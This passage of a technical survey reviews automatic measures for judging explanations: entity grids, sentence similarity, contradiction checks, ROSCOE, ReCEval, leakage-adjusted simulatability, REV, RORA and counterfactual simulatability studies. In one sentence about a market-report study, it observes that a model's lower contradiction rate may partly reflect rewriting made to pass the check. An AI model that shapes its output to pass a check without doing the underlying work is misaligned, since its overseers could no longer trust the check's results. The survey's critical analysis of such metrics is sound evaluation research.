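If the grid recorded only whether a thing was present, and not its grammatical role, the original explanation and its reversal would have exactly the same transition counts. *What's in a Summary?* (2021), a study of hospital summaries, used this simpler kind of grid because it had no reliable way to identify subjects and objects in medical notes. Instead of counting transitions, it fed the grid to a neural network, which can preserve more of the order.

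Even the full grid misses a lot. The two continuations of Jane's journey produce identical transitions, because in both she stays the subject and one new object appears. The technical answer about the sky is a single sentence, so it has no transitions. *Coherence Models for Dialogue* (2018) notes that the grid covers only neighbouring sentences and that many transitions are too rare to learn from. In the real-world texts in *Discourse Coherence in the Wild* (2018), entities recurred so rarely that basic grid models often barely beat a simple baseline.

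### Similarity between neighbouring sentences

An embedding is a list of numbers that represents the meaning of a text, arranged so that texts with similar meanings have lists that point in similar directions. The cosine of the angle between two embeddings is 1 if they point the same way and near 0 if they are unrelated. A simple coherence score is the average cosine between neighbouring sentences:

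similarity = [cos(v₁, v₂) + cos(v₂, v₃) + … + cos(vₙ₋₁, vₙ)] / (n − 1),

where v₁ is the embedding of the first sentence and n is the number of sentences. *Neural Net Models for Open-Domain Discourse Coherence* (2016) used this score as a comparison method, with the average of a sentence's word embeddings as the embedding of the sentence.

Suppose the cosine is 0.6 between sentences 1 and 2 of the short explanation, 0.7 between sentences 2 and 3, and 0.3 between sentences 1 and 3. The original order scores (0.6 + 0.7) / 2 = 0.65, and swapping the last two sentences lowers the score to 0.5. But reversing the whole text leaves it at 0.65, because the same sentences are still neighbours and the cosine between two sentences doesn't depend on which comes first.

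An answer consisting of the first sentence written three times would score 1, the highest possible value, because a sentence is most similar to its own copy. Repetition also raises the score of the circular answer about the sky. An everyday comparison might help a lay reader, but it can lower the score because it introduces new words.

Similarity also doesn't show whether two sentences contradict each other. "Air scatters blue light more than red light" and "Air scatters red light more than blue light" contain the same words, so averaging their word embeddings gives both sentences the same embedding and a cosine similarity of 1. Newer embeddings reflect word order, but sentences about the same subject still tend to have similar embeddings, even when they contradict each other.

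### Checking for contradictions

Contradictions need a different tool. A natural language inference model takes two statements and estimates the probability that the second follows from the first, contradicts it or is neutral. A program can run this check on every pair of sentences in an explanation and use the highest contradiction probability:

consistency = 1 − max p(sentence i contradicts sentence j).

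The contradictory answer about the sky has four sentences, which form six pairs. If the model gives 0.95 to the two sentences about scattering and less to every other pair, the answer scores 0.05. The formula uses the maximum because one contradiction can ruin an argument. Adding the system's answer as a final statement also checks for conflicts between the reasons and the answer.

Longer explanations have more sentence pairs, so they produce more false alarms and can score worse just because they are longer. If the model wrongly flags 2% of consistent pairs and its errors are independent, it will flag 11% of consistent four-sentence explanations, which have 6 pairs, and 60% of consistent ten-sentence ones, which have 45. An explanation that describes a common mistake and then corrects it may also look inconsistent.

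Some contradictions appear only when three or more statements are considered together. For example, any two of these statements can be true together, but all three cannot: "The alarm sounds whenever the door opens. The door opened. The alarm did not sound."

### ROSCOE and ReCEval

These checks became part of two sets of scores for chains of thought, *ROSCOE* (Golovneva, Chen and colleagues, 2022), which has 18 scores, and the smaller *ReCEval* (Prasad, Saha and colleagues, 2023). Most of the scores don't need a reference solution. The table lists the ones closest to coherence, along with ReCEval's score for whether a step helps.

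| Score | Formula | What lowers it |
|---|---|---|
| ROSCOE self-consistency | 1 − max p(step i contradicts step j) | Two steps that disagree |
| ROSCOE repetition | (1 − max cos(step i, step j)) / 2 | A step that paraphrases an earlier one |
| ROSCOE perplexity | 1 / perplexity | Wording that a language model finds hard to predict |
| ReCEval, within a step | p(the step's conclusion follows from its premises) | A conclusion without enough support |
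| ReCEval, between steps | 1 − max p(earlier statement contradicts the conclusion) | Conflict with the question or an earlier conclusion |
| ReCEval information gain | log p(answer, given steps 1 to i) − log p(answer, given steps 1 to i − 1) | A step that doesn't make the answer easier to predict |

ROSCOE's repetition score uses the same cosine as the similarity measure, but a high value counts against the text. ROSCOE also lists its perplexity score under "language coherence", although that group covers predictable wording and grammar, which are closer to fluency.

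Information gain needs a second language model to predict the answer. If that model gives the answer a probability of 0.2 before a step and 0.6 after it, the gain is the natural logarithm of 0.6/0.2, or about 1.10. A step that only repeats the previous one might leave the probability at 0.6, for a gain of 0. ReCEval gives a chain the score of its lowest-scoring step. This is strict, since Prasad and colleagues found that only 73% of good, human-written chains had a positive gain at every step. Between 35% and 39% of chains with a deliberately useless step also had a positive gain at every step.

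The results also depend on how many earlier steps each conclusion is checked against. When Prasad and colleagues used only the step before it, their measure's correlation with inserted negations was 0.79, compared with 0.90 when they used all the earlier steps. A measure that compares only adjacent steps misses contradictions between steps that are further apart.

Both teams report Somers' D, another rank correlation. For two chains that differ in quality and don't have tied scores, a D of 0.5 means the score ranks the better chain higher 75% of the time. The table shows some of Prasad and colleagues' results. The first two columns of figures come from science reasoning chains that they deliberately damaged. The last two come from people's coherence ratings of model-written chains for school arithmetic and for questions about a passage.

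| Score | Inserted negation | Swap error | Rated coherence, arithmetic | Rated coherence, passages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERTScore | 0.02 | 0.07 | 0.23 | −0.12 |
| ROSCOE semantic similarity | 0.40 | 0.09 | 0.17 | 0.36 |
| ROSCOE logical inference | 0.82 | 0.16 | 0.26 | 0.24 |
| ReCEval correctness | 0.88 | 0.39 | 0.31 | 0.32 |

BERTScore, a general measure of how closely two texts match, was useless for detecting inserted negations, while ROSCOE's logical inference scores detected them very well. But the two matched people's coherence ratings for arithmetic about equally well, at 0.23 and 0.26. ReCEval fell from 0.88 to 0.31, so it ordered about two-thirds of the differently rated pairs correctly, compared with half by guessing. Even these figures overstate performance, because each set contains several scores and the table gives only the best. The passage results are also weak evidence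 of how steps connect, since fewer than a fifth of those chains had more than one step.

Golovneva and colleagues found a similar gap. On six damaged collections, ROSCOE's semantic similarity group reached between 0.62 and 1.00 for the type of damage it detected best. On five collections that experts had judged, its best results were between 0.41 and 0.82. The scores were also not comparable between collections. A repetition cut-off of about 0.95 worked on one collection but would have flagged nearly every chain in another, including the undamaged ones.

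### What recent studies use

ROSCOE and ReCEval were developed when models often made mistakes in school arithmetic and wrote only a few steps. A chain of 200 steps has 19,900 pairs of steps to check for contradictions, so even at a very low false-alarm rate, false alarms would far outnumber real contradictions.

Recent studies of explanations share no standard measure of coherence. Paraschou, Arapakis and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the XAI Gap*, scored the "coherence" and "consistency" of explanations of a health-data system by comparing them with reference explanations. Their headline correlation of 0.92 reflects how well the explanations ranked the system's inputs by importance, not their coherence. Other researchers ask people to rate coherence or prompt a language model for a score.

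A language model can also replace the inference model. Prasad and colleagues tried this in 2023 with GPT-3.5 on 50 chains and got about the same result on inserted negations (0.91, compared with 0.88 for the inference model). The July 2026 study *Using LLMs for Explainable, Data-Driven Insight Generation from Time Series* also has a language model rewrite the explanation before checking it. The explanations are market reports that give reasons for a forecast of the NASDAQ-100 share index. The model turns each report into statements of the form "{change} in {subject} caused by {reason}". It then judges whether each statement can be true given a fixed list of axioms, such as that a sustained rise in interest rates cannot cause share prices to rise. A confident "false" counts as a contradiction, and an unsure "false" counts as ambiguous.

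Reports by human analysts had the lowest contradiction rate, followed by those from o3, a reasoning model, and then those from the smaller GPT-4o-mini. The o3 result comes from only five reports, compared with 100 for each of the others. The study also varied the model's input. Describing the data's trends in words cut the rate from 0.087 to 0.065, while adding news summaries or example reports barely changed it (0.086 and 0.090).

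The study calls this internal consistency, but the procedure compares each statement only with the axioms, not with the other statements. If the axioms allow falling unemployment to push share prices either up or down, a report could claim both about the same week and pass. A report with an unusual but consistent theory could fail. One of the two worked examples in the prompt is "The Earth is flat", labelled false, which tests truth rather than coherence. An axiom about scattering would catch the false explanation that the sky is blue because it reflects the sea, but comparing the statements with each other would not.

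The fixed sentence form also leaves out statements that aren't about cause and effect, so the check can miss contradictions between them. For example, the sample report describes its year-end target of 20,100 as about 3% above the current level, but the target is 5.1% above the only past level the report gives, the previous week's 19,127. These figures conflict unless the index had risen sharply within days. The study doesn't compare its contradiction rates with people's judgments. The system also sends flagged statements back to the model for rewriting, so a lower rate may partly reflect revisions made to pass the check.

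### Damaging texts on purpose

Researchers can test a coherence score on damaged texts without collecting ratings from readers, but they need to damage the texts in several ways, as the short explanation of the sky shows.

| Damage | Entity grid | Average similarity | Pairwise contradiction check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse the sentences | Changes | Exactly the same | Little or no change |
| Delete the middle sentence | Loses both links | Falls (0.65 to 0.3) | Little or no change |
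| Add "The air does not scatter blue light" after the second sentence | Gains links | Probably rises | Falls |

In *APPLS*, Guo, August and colleagues (2023) ran the largest of these tests on explanatory text. They altered plain-language summaries of biomedical research in 11 ways, by increasing amounts, and recorded how the scores from 14 measures changed. To test coherence, they shuffled the sentences, counting a complete reversal of their order as 100% damage. Most of the automatic measures compare a text with a human-written summary.

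| Change | Measures that responded correctly | Failures |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffle the sentences | BERTScore and LENS, a trained measure of simplified text | GPT-4's ratings responded less than they did to other damage |
| Delete sentences or add irrelevant ones | BERTScore, ROUGE, BLEU, QAEval and perplexity | All five also got worse when the team added useful definitions |
| Alter the facts, for example by negating sentences | BERTScore, QAEval and perplexity, in general | BERTScore and perplexity also reacted to harmless synonyms |
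| Change the numbers | No automatic measure | |

No measure responded correctly to everything, so Guo and colleagues recommend using several, with LENS for coherence. LENS is hard to use on most explanations because it needs a human-written version of the text for comparison. GPT-4 didn't need one, but its ratings were weakest on coherence. The GPT-4 model tested dates from June 2023, so the result may not hold for current models.

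Guo and colleagues had two biologists check the unaltered texts, but nobody rated the shuffled versions. Some summaries may read nearly as well in another order, particularly if they list separate findings. In those cases the score should stay the same, but the test counts that as a failure.

A score can also pass a damage test and still be poor at choosing between good explanations. In a damage test, the two texts have the same subject, writer and vocabulary, and one has an obvious fault. Two systems' explanations of the same claim differ in many ways, and often neither has an obvious fault. *Discourse Coherence in the Wild* provides direct evidence that the tasks differ. A model that ignored sentence order, and so could not tell a text from its shuffled copy, did relatively well at separating texts of low and high coherence. It sometimes beat a more complex model that used sentence order.

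Current language models rarely scramble their sentences, and people already rate their explanations as highly coherent. A more useful test would be to show readers pairs of unaltered explanations for the same question, ask which is more coherent, and count how often the score is higher for the one they chose.

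## Measuring what an explanation adds beyond the answer

The circular answer about the sky would score well on most coherence metrics, although a reader learns nothing new from it. Researchers have built several automatic measures to detect this fault. Nearly all of them work on rationales, because a rationale comes with an answer that a program can try to predict.

### The obvious test and why it fails

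The simplest test is whether a rationale helps a second model, the evaluator, predict the answer. The calculation is the same as for ReCEval's information gain but covers the whole rationale at once. If the evaluator gives the answer a probability of 0.5 from the question alone and 0.8 with the rationale, the gain is log(0.8 / 0.5) = 0.47 nats, the unit of information for natural logarithms.

Jiang, Lu and colleagues (2024) ran this test in *RORA* on StrategyQA, a collection of yes-or-no questions that each take several facts to answer. For the question of whether Chuck Norris could ride a horse, the collection supplies the facts that Norris is a person, that horses are bigger than people and that people can ride horses. Lists of facts like this one gained 0.121 nats on average, while a sentence such as "The answer is True" gained 0.673. An evaluator that starts at a probability of 0.5 can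 gain at most 0.69, so a rationale that only states the answer scored close to the maximum.

This fault is called label leakage, where the rationale restates the answer without supporting it. A vacuous rationale does this less openly by combining the question and answer into one statement, such as "Chuck Norris could ride a horse". Vacuous rationales gained 0.505 nats. ReCEval's information gain has the same weakness.

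Leakage is hard to remove because a good rationale should also make the answer easy to predict. A reader can work out the answer from the fact that people can ride horses, or can simply be told it, and deleting the answer words doesn't show which happened. *READER* (2026) describes a system that judges whether a person or an AI wrote a text and gives a rationale for its verdict. A separate classifier recovered the verdict from the rationale alone with 99.97% accuracy, and with 99.82% accuracy after the words "AI" and "human" were removed. These figures don't show whether the rationales describe real evidence or are just phrased differently for each verdict.

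### Averaging over leaking and non-leaking rationales

Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, proposed the first repair. Their evaluator predicts the answer that the explained system gave, whether or not it was correct. Each rationale scores 1 if it turns a wrong prediction into a right one, −1 if it does the reverse, and 0 if it makes no difference. The evaluator also makes a prediction from the rationale alone, without the question. If that prediction is right, the rationale counts as leaking. Leakage-adjusted simulatability, or LAS, is

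LAS = ½ × (average score of leaking rationales + average score of non-leaking rationales).

Suppose that 80 of 100 rationales leak. For those 80, the evaluator gets 60 answers right from the question alone and all 80 with the rationale, a gain of 25 percentage points. For the other 20, it gets 12 right from the question alone and 10 with the rationale, a loss of 10 points. The overall gain is 18 points, but LAS is 7.5 because it gives the 20 non-leaking rationales as a group the same weight as the 80 leaking ones.

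Rationales that help an evaluator predict a system's answers can still score poorly once the score is adjusted for leakage. In one test, the task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, and one system's rationales let the evaluator predict 93.7% of the system's answers. Their leakage-adjusted simulatability (LAS) was −15.8 points, because the rationales that didn't give away the answer tended to mislead the evaluator.

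But LAS only reduces the reward for leakage. In the example, the 80 leaking rationales would gain the same 25 points if they all read "The answer is True". The non-leaking group can also be tiny. Hase and colleagues estimate that human-written rationales leak about 85% of the time in CoS-E, a collection of rationales for everyday multiple-choice questions, and about 97% of the time in e-SNLI, which covers the sentence task. About 3% of the rationales in e-SNLI therefore determine half of the score. If every rationale leaks, the score is undefined because the formula divides by zero. Hase and colleagues don't regard leakage as a defect in itself, since good rationales usually leak too.

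Three of the researchers checked the evaluator by doing its prediction task themselves for 600 rationales. They agreed with the evaluator about whether a rationale leaked in 78% of cases, calculated from their counts. Agreement about whether it helped was much weaker, with a Spearman correlation of 0.29. Of the 159 rationales that corrected the evaluator's prediction, only 50 corrected the person's. In most of the other cases, the rationale did not change the person's prediction.

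The team also collected 902 quality ratings from crowdworkers, which showed no clear relation to LAS. The best predictor of a high rating was whether the evaluator could guess the answer from the rationale alone. The difference was small (3.21 against 3.02 on a five-point scale for the sentence task), but it complicates validating a leakage measure against general quality ratings. If raters slightly prefer leaking rationales, a measure that gives no credit for leakage will agree with them less.

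### Predicting the correct answer instead

Wiegreffe, Marasović and Smith (2020), in *Measuring Association Between Labels and Free-Text Rationales*, used a simpler score, which later papers call rationale quality. It is the evaluator's accuracy when given the question and rationale, minus its accuracy when given only the question. The evaluator predicts the correct answer rather than the system's, because the researchers were adding noise to their systems' input, which often made the output too garbled to predict.

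On a later version of CoS-E, human-written rationales raised the evaluator's accuracy from 61.8% to 80.8%, for a score of 19.1 points. Rationales from a model that generated its answer and explanation together lowered accuracy to 55.7%, for a score of −6.1. This is close to the model's own accuracy of 55.6%, which suggests that the evaluator mostly chose the answers the rationales supported, right or wrong, and that the score therefore measured how often the model was right.

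Wiegreffe and colleagues point out that a low rationale quality score can mean either that the rationales are poor or that they clearly explain wrong answers. The metric also does not correct for leakage, since restating the correct answer is the surest way to raise the evaluator's accuracy.

### REV: comparison with a vacuous rationale

Chen, Brahman and colleagues (2022), in *REV*, changed the starting point. They compare a rationale with a vacuous one, so that merely restating the answer earns nothing. Their measure builds on conditional V-information, the amount of information that a given family of models, V, can use. A rationale in Latin contains plenty of information, but none that is usable by models that read only English. The definition is

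I_V(R → Y | B) = H_V(Y | B) − H_V(Y | R, B),

where Y is the answer, R the rationale and B the vacuous rationale. H_V(Y | B) is the uncertainty about the answer that remains after the best model in the family has read B. It is the lowest average value of −log(probability of the answer) that any model in V can reach. The difference is the uncertainty that the rationale removes beyond what the vacuous statement had already removed.

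For a single rationale, the formula becomes

REV(x, y, r) = log g[r, b](y) − log g′[b](y).

Here x is the question, y is the answer being explained, r is the rationale, and b is the vacuous rationale that a program makes from x and y. The evaluator g learns to predict the answer from r and b together, while a second evaluator, g′, learns to predict it from b alone. The square brackets hold each evaluator's input, so g[r, b](y) is the probability that g gives to y when its input is r and b.

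One of Chen and colleagues' questions is "Where can personal mushrooms be kept fresh?", and the answer is "refrigerator". The vacuous rationale is "Personal mushrooms can be kept fresh in the refrigerator." Suppose an explanation says that refrigerators are cold and that cold slows decay. If g′ gives "refrigerator" a probability of 0.6 given only the vacuous statement, and g gives it 0.9 given both the statement and the explanation, REV is log(0.9 / 0.6) = 0.41 nats. A rationale that repeated the vacuous statement would score about 0. One that described how mushrooms grow in damp cellars might lower the probability to 0.3 and score −0.69.

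The predictions of g′ can be uncertain even when its input statement contains the answer, because g′ isn't given the question and has to infer which part of the statement was the answer.

Chen and colleagues tested REV on ECQA, a second set of rationales for the same kind of everyday multiple-choice question. They compared rationales from four sources, and REV scores ranked the sources in the same order as crowdworkers' ratings of 230 examples.

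| Source of the rationale | Average REV |
|---|---|
| Crowdworkers | 0.79 |
| Model shown the correct answer | 0.78 |
| Model that answered, then explained | 0.58 |
| Model that explained, then answered | 0.56 |

LAS and rationale quality put the last two the other way round, and both gave high scores to vacuous rationales.

The scores of individual rationales are less convincing. Chen and colleagues collected sentences that mention the answer but don't explain it. For a question about how dogs communicate, "Bark is covering" scored −4.37, while a crowdworker's rationale scored 2.11. But for a question about where to put a car near a house, "Driveways are located in cars" scored 0.43, almost as much as the crowdworker's 0.48. In another test, a model with noisy input chose "backache" as the likely result of a day's housework and defined it as being "unable to move backwards or forwards in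 a straight line", which scored 1.33. Without noise, the same model answered correctly and gave a more sensible rationale, which scored 1.36.

REV also works only if the vacuous rationale leaves some doubt about the answer. If g′ already gives the answer a probability of 0.99, no rationale can score more than 0.01. This happens easily with yes-or-no questions, because a vacuous rationale such as "Chuck Norris could ride a horse" shows that the answer is yes. It may also partly explain why crowdworkers' rationales for the sentence task averaged only 0.075. Chen and colleagues attribute that score to formulaic rationales of the form "A implies B", but the vacuous rationales for the task contain much the same words.

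Jiang and colleagues found another weakness in REV. A rationale that only restates the question adds nothing for a person who already has the question, but it scored 0.436, higher than human-written rationales in any of the three collections they tested. The evaluator can probably identify the answer by comparing the question with the vacuous statement.

### RORA: training an evaluator to ignore the leak

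Jiang and colleagues' own measure, RORA, goes back to comparing the rationale with the question alone, but its evaluator has learned to ignore words that leak the answer.

First, a small model learns to predict the answer from the rationale alone. A standard method then estimates each word's average contribution to the predictions across the whole collection and flags every word above a threshold. Jiang and colleagues chose a weak model because it can't follow reasoning, so whatever it relies on is likely to be a shortcut, such as the word "True".

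Next, another model rewrites the flagged words once for each possible answer, so "The answer is True" is paired with "The answer is False". A fact such as "People can ride horses" mostly stays the same, because the model can fill the gaps from the question without knowing the answer. Blanking out the words instead would leave clues. For example, a gap before a verb in an unexpected form suggests that "did not" was there.

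Finally, the evaluator trains on all the versions together, each still paired with the correct answer. It now meets "The answer is False" beside questions whose answer is yes, so those words stop being useful. An extra penalty in training, called invariant risk minimisation, pushes the evaluator towards clues that work equally well in every version. The RORA score is the average of

log p(answer, given question and rationale) − log p(answer, given question).

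The first probability comes from the trained evaluator and the second from a model that sees only the question.

Jiang and colleagues tested the measures on StrategyQA with four kinds of text: the collected facts with the answer at the end, the same facts without the answer, and two uninformative kinds. A good measure should give the first two about the same score and put both well above the other two.

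| Measure | Collected facts | Facts plus the answer | Vacuous | Answer only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RORA, T5 evaluator | 0.115 | 0.119 | 0.043 | 0.038 |
| RORA, DeBERTa evaluator | 0.381 | 0.348 | 0.026 | 0.024 |
| Same test without the repairs | 0.121 | 0.673 | 0.505 | 0.673 |
| REV | −0.038 | 0.145 | −0.005 | 0.147 |
| LAS | 0.024 | undefined | 0.131 | undefined |
| Rationale quality | 0.138 | 0.406 | 0.376 | 0.406 |

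RORA is the only metric that passes the test. Adding the answer to the facts raises the rationale quality score from 0.138 to 0.406, the same score the answer gets without any facts. Under REV, the facts score lower than the vacuous statements.

The absolute size of a RORA score means little because it depends on the evaluator. The same lists of facts scored 0.115 with a smaller evaluator and 0.381 with the larger DeBERTa evaluator, which made more use of them. A score of 0.115 corresponds to raising the probability of the correct answer from 0.50 to 0.56 on every question, and 0.381 to raising it from 0.50 to 0.73.

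RORA's results also depend on its settings. With a flagging threshold of 0.1, the DeBERTa version still gave vacuous rationales a clearly positive score, which fell to about zero at 0.01. When Jiang and colleagues made the training penalty very strong, all scores fell towards zero because the evaluator unlearned the useful clues as well. A wide range of settings in between worked. Someone using RORA on a new collection would have to find that range again, for instance by writing a few vacuous rationales and checking that they score near zero.

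### Agreement with human ratings

The texts in that table have obvious faults, which makes the test easier. Jiang and colleagues also had four language models write rationales for the 229 questions in their test set. Three crowdworkers rated each rationale. A rationale that didn't support the answer got −1, and the others got 0 to 3 for how much they added beyond the question and answer.

| Measure | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | Llama 2 7B | Flan-T5 Large |
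|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crowdworkers | 2.69 | 2.32 | 1.16 | 0.39 |
| RORA, T5 evaluator | 0.283 | 0.253 | 0.100 | 0.061 |
| Rationale quality | 0.316 | 0.311 | 0.121 | 0.071 |
| LAS | 0.161 | 0.215 | 0.084 | 0.027 |
| REV | −0.066 | −0.083 | −0.035 | −0.013 |

RORA matches the crowdworkers' order, but so does rationale quality, which has no protection against leakage. The four models differ so much in ability that almost any sensible measure should rank them correctly, so the match is weak evidence for RORA. REV's failure is more informative, since REV gave its best score to the model people rated worst.

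Scoring individual rationales is a harder test, on which RORA's scores had a Pearson correlation of 0.36 with the crowdworkers' ratings, compared with 0.05 for REV's. A correlation of 0.36 is similar to those of the best reading-level formulas on plain-language summaries. A correlation of this size is enough to compare two systems over many questions, but not to decide which of two rationales for one question is better.

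GPT-4's rationales scored more than twice as high as the facts that people had collected. The collected facts are only a list, so the reader has to connect them. A model's rationale often spells out the connection, which crowdworkers and evaluators may both find useful.

### What a score does not cover

RORA needs a list of possible answers, ideally "True" and "False", because it rewrites the leaking words for each one. Jiang and colleagues also used it on ECQA, where each question has its own five options, after replacing the model that flags leaking words. Human-written rationales scored 1.30, or 1.33 with the answer appended, compared with 0.325 for vacuous rationales and 0.025 for the answer alone. The human-written rationales in ECQA are also partly vacuous. In one, the writer calls Rio de Janeiro a huge seaside city with famous beaches, states that it "is known for disco", and then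 rules out the other options mostly by denying that they are known for it. A question like "Why is the sky blue?" has no list of answers, so none of these measures can directly score explanations of it.

The evaluators are also mostly versions of T5, a model from 2019, and they have to be trained on the same kind of rationales they will score. Chen and colleagues warn that REV is only as good as the human-written rationales used in this training. Replacing T5 with a current model would not fully solve the problem, because an evaluator that already gives the correct answer a probability of 0.98 from the question alone can gain at most about 0.02 nats, however much the rationale would teach a person. An evaluator that is too weak may fail to use a good rationale. The score therefore measures what is new to one model, which may differ from what is new to a given reader.

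Longer rationales may score higher simply because they are longer, but the correlation reported in *Rationales Are Not Silver Bullets* (2025) does not prove this. The paper finds a correlation of 0.895 between the V-information of rationales and their average length across seven collections. Five of the seven V-information values lie within 0.005 of zero, so the correlation depends mainly on the other two. One of those two is a collection of school arithmetic problems, where working through the steps may really help.

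A high REV score also doesn't mean the answer is right. Chen and colleagues applied REV to chains of thought that two language models wrote for everyday questions. GPT-3 answered 77% correctly and LaMDA 59%, yet LaMDA's average REV was slightly higher, at 0.99 compared with 0.92. Both models usually gave reasons that supported their answers, right or wrong. Chen and colleagues intend REV to work this way, and recommend reporting it together with accuracy.

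The facts in a rationale can be wrong too. When GPT-4 was asked whether the Great Wall of China could connect the Dodgers' city to the White Sox's, it wrote that the wall is 1,948 km long, named the two cities and concluded "yes". The wall is several times longer than that, and 1,948 km would not reach from Los Angeles to Chicago. The crowdworkers were told not to use their knowledge of the world to judge such claims, so their ratings can't show whether RORA detects such errors.

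### Longer explanations

These measures were developed for very short texts. Human-written rationales in e-SNLI average about 12 tokens (words or pieces of words). *Measuring Reasoning Utility in LLMs via Conditional Entropy Reduction* (Guo, 2025) studied chains of thought that average between about 1,300 and 1,900 tokens, depending on the branch of mathematics.

Guo measured how uncertainty about the answer changed along these chains. Qwen2.5-32B and GPT-4o solved problems from MATH, a set of competition problems. Guo then fed each solution to a smaller model one step at a time and calculated that model's entropy over the answer after each step. Entropy is high when a model spreads its probability over many possibilities and low when it favours one. Entropy fell steadily in chains that ended in a correct answer. In chains that ended in a wrong answer, it often stayed flat or rose, and where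 it fell, it stayed higher than in the correct chains.

Guo also tried the quantity that REV and RORA use, the probability of the correct answer. It did not consistently separate correct chains from incorrect ones, and was often higher for the latter. This suggests that the older measures may not work well for long mathematical reasoning, although the result comes from one set of problems and one small reader model.

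Entropy has its own flaw, because it also falls when a reader becomes sure of something false. *The Stepwise Informativeness Assumption* (2026) proves this with an example. A question has two possible answers, each with a probability of 0.5. The next step raises the probability of the correct answer to 0.9 half the time and lowers it to 0.1 the other half. Entropy drops from 0.69 to 0.33 nats in both cases, so the step always looks informative. But the average gain in the correct answer's log probability is ½ log(0.9 / 0.5) + ½ log(0.1 / 0.5) = −0.51 nats.

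*Knowledge or Reasoning?* (2025) measures how much each step lowers the correct answer's perplexity, which falls as the answer's probability rises, and averages this improvement over all steps. If each improvement is a simple difference, the intermediate values cancel out, and the average is just the total change divided by the number of steps. A chain of ten useful steps could then get the same score as a chain of nine empty steps followed by "The answer is 54".

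RORA removes leakage from short explanations, but none of these three studies does so for long ones. *Answer-Conditioned Chains of Thought Degrade Verifiable-Reasoning Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) at least detects it, using the "answer-first rate", which is the share of chains that state the correct answer within the first 20% of the reasoning. Two models trained on reasoning written without access to the answer stated it this early in about 36% of their own solutions. The rates were 48.7% and 45.2% for models trained on reasoning written with access to the answer. Some early mentions may be coincidences, since a short answer such as 4 can easily appear in the working.

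For this reason, *Beyond Repeated Sampling* (2026) uses a language model instead of exact text matching to check whether hints for mathematics problems state the answer or an equivalent value. It finds that 0.44% of them do. This check would miss a hint that stops one trivial step short of the answer. *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (2026) cuts off the reasoning before the final answer and asks a reader model to predict that answer. This removes an explicit statement of the answer at the end but leaves any earlier clues in place.

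Other methods use a language model to judge how much new information a rationale contains, without a prediction step. *Believing without Seeing* (2025) has GPT-4o list the information in a rationale that the question and answer don't already contain, and counts the rationale as informative if the list has at least one item. *Are Rationales Necessary and Sufficient?* (2026) has a language model rate from 1 to 5 how much new knowledge a rationale provides beyond the claim it discusses. Both methods work without trained evaluators or a fixed set of answers, so they suit long explanations better. But new information isn't always relevant. "Bark is covering" adds information to a question about how dogs communicate, and the first method gives a rationale with one irrelevant item the same score as a rationale with ten good reasons.

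A deliberately empty explanation is a useful control with any measure. Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026), in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, examined tests in which a language model predicts a classifier's output from explanations of how the classifier works. To stop the model from solving the task by itself, researchers can replace class names like "surgeon" with codes like "Class_0". Poché and colleagues added an "explanation" that only linked each code to its real name. It beat every genuine method they compared it with, although it contained nothing about how the classifier worked. They recommend including such a control whenever class names are hidden. For rationales, the equivalent is to score the answer alone, the vacuous statement, and the real rationale with the answer appended.

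## Testing whether an explanation helps predict the model

RORA and similar measures score how much information a rationale adds about a single question. A reader can also learn about the model from an explanation. If a model rates a patient as likely to have heart disease and gives the patient's age as its reason, the reader should be able to guess how it would rate a similar patient who is 20 years younger. Simulatability is how well someone who has read an explanation can predict the model's outputs.

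Leakage-adjusted simulatability tests whether an explanation helps predict the model's answer to the question being explained, so an explanation can help just by stating that answer. Most later studies test predictions of the model's answer to a changed question, for which the original answer is only a clue. Researchers call this counterfactual simulatability.

### Predicting the answer to a changed question

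In an example from *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026), a model answers "no" when asked whether Dustin Hoffman's Oscars could replace the pins in a bowling alley. The changed question is whether the Oscars could replace them if someone modified them to match the size, shape and weight of standard pins.

A reader predicts the model's answer to the modified question, first from the two questions and the original "no", then again after reading the model's explanation. Two reasons in the explanation, the Oscars' different shape and weight, no longer apply after the change. The third, that the game would probably damage the Oscars, could still apply to the modified ones. The reader has to work out which reasons affect the model's answer more.

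The researchers then put the changed question to the model. A prediction counts as right if it matches the model's answer, even if that answer is silly. The score is accuracy with the explanations minus accuracy without them. If readers predict 60 of 100 answers without explanations and 68 with them, the score is 8 percentage points.

Readers asked to predict the model's answer to a changed question can easily answer it themselves instead. Hong and Roth told participants to guess the model's answer even if they thought it unreasonable. A language model making the predictions needs the same instruction. *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) includes a warning in its prompt that the model being predicted has imperfect accuracy.

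*Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) was the first paper to apply this test to free-text explanations. If a model's explanation is that eagles can fly because all birds can fly, a reader will expect it to answer that penguins can fly too. Precision is the share of such expectations that the model's answers confirm. On StrategyQA, the set of yes-or-no questions used to test RORA, precision was about 77% for GPT-3.5's explanations and 81–84% for GPT-4's. As a check, the team had models justify the answer they had not chosen, and precision fell from 83% to 38%.

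However, precision lacks a baseline showing how well readers predict without the explanation. A reader might have predicted most of the same answers from the original question and answer alone, so the later studies measure how much the explanation improves readers' predictions.

### People and model raters on the same task

Hong and Roth collected explanations for StrategyQA questions from GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 3.3, some written as chains of thought and others written after the answer. They made seven altered versions of each question, one from each of three language models and four from fixed recipes. The table shows how often people correctly predicted GPT-4's answers.

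| Change | Example | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written by GPT-3.5 | – | 56% | 54% |
| Written by GPT-4 | – | 46% | 47% |
| Written by Llama 3.3 | – | 58% | 58% |
| Reverse an assumption | "If there were no king of France but a president instead…" | 36% | 40% |
| Add context | "Given that this animal is a large wild tiger…" | 76% | 82% |
| Replace a word | "car" becomes "sports car" | 76% | 80% |
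| Change a quantity | "all birds" becomes "some birds" | 82% | 84% |

The 28 participants, all students, saw 50 questions in these seven versions. They made their predictions first without the explanation and then with it. Their overall accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, a difference that could easily be chance in a study of this size, and some of the rise may come from seeing the question a second time. Their confidence rose much more, from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale.

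Two language models did the same task on a larger set, and their predictions improved far more. The weaker rater, GPT-3.5-turbo, gained 0.302 on average from chains of thought and 0.315 from explanations written afterwards, where 1 would be a rise from no correct predictions to all correct. The stronger rater, GPT-4.1, gained 0.149 and 0.156. It already predicted better without the explanation, so it had less room to improve.

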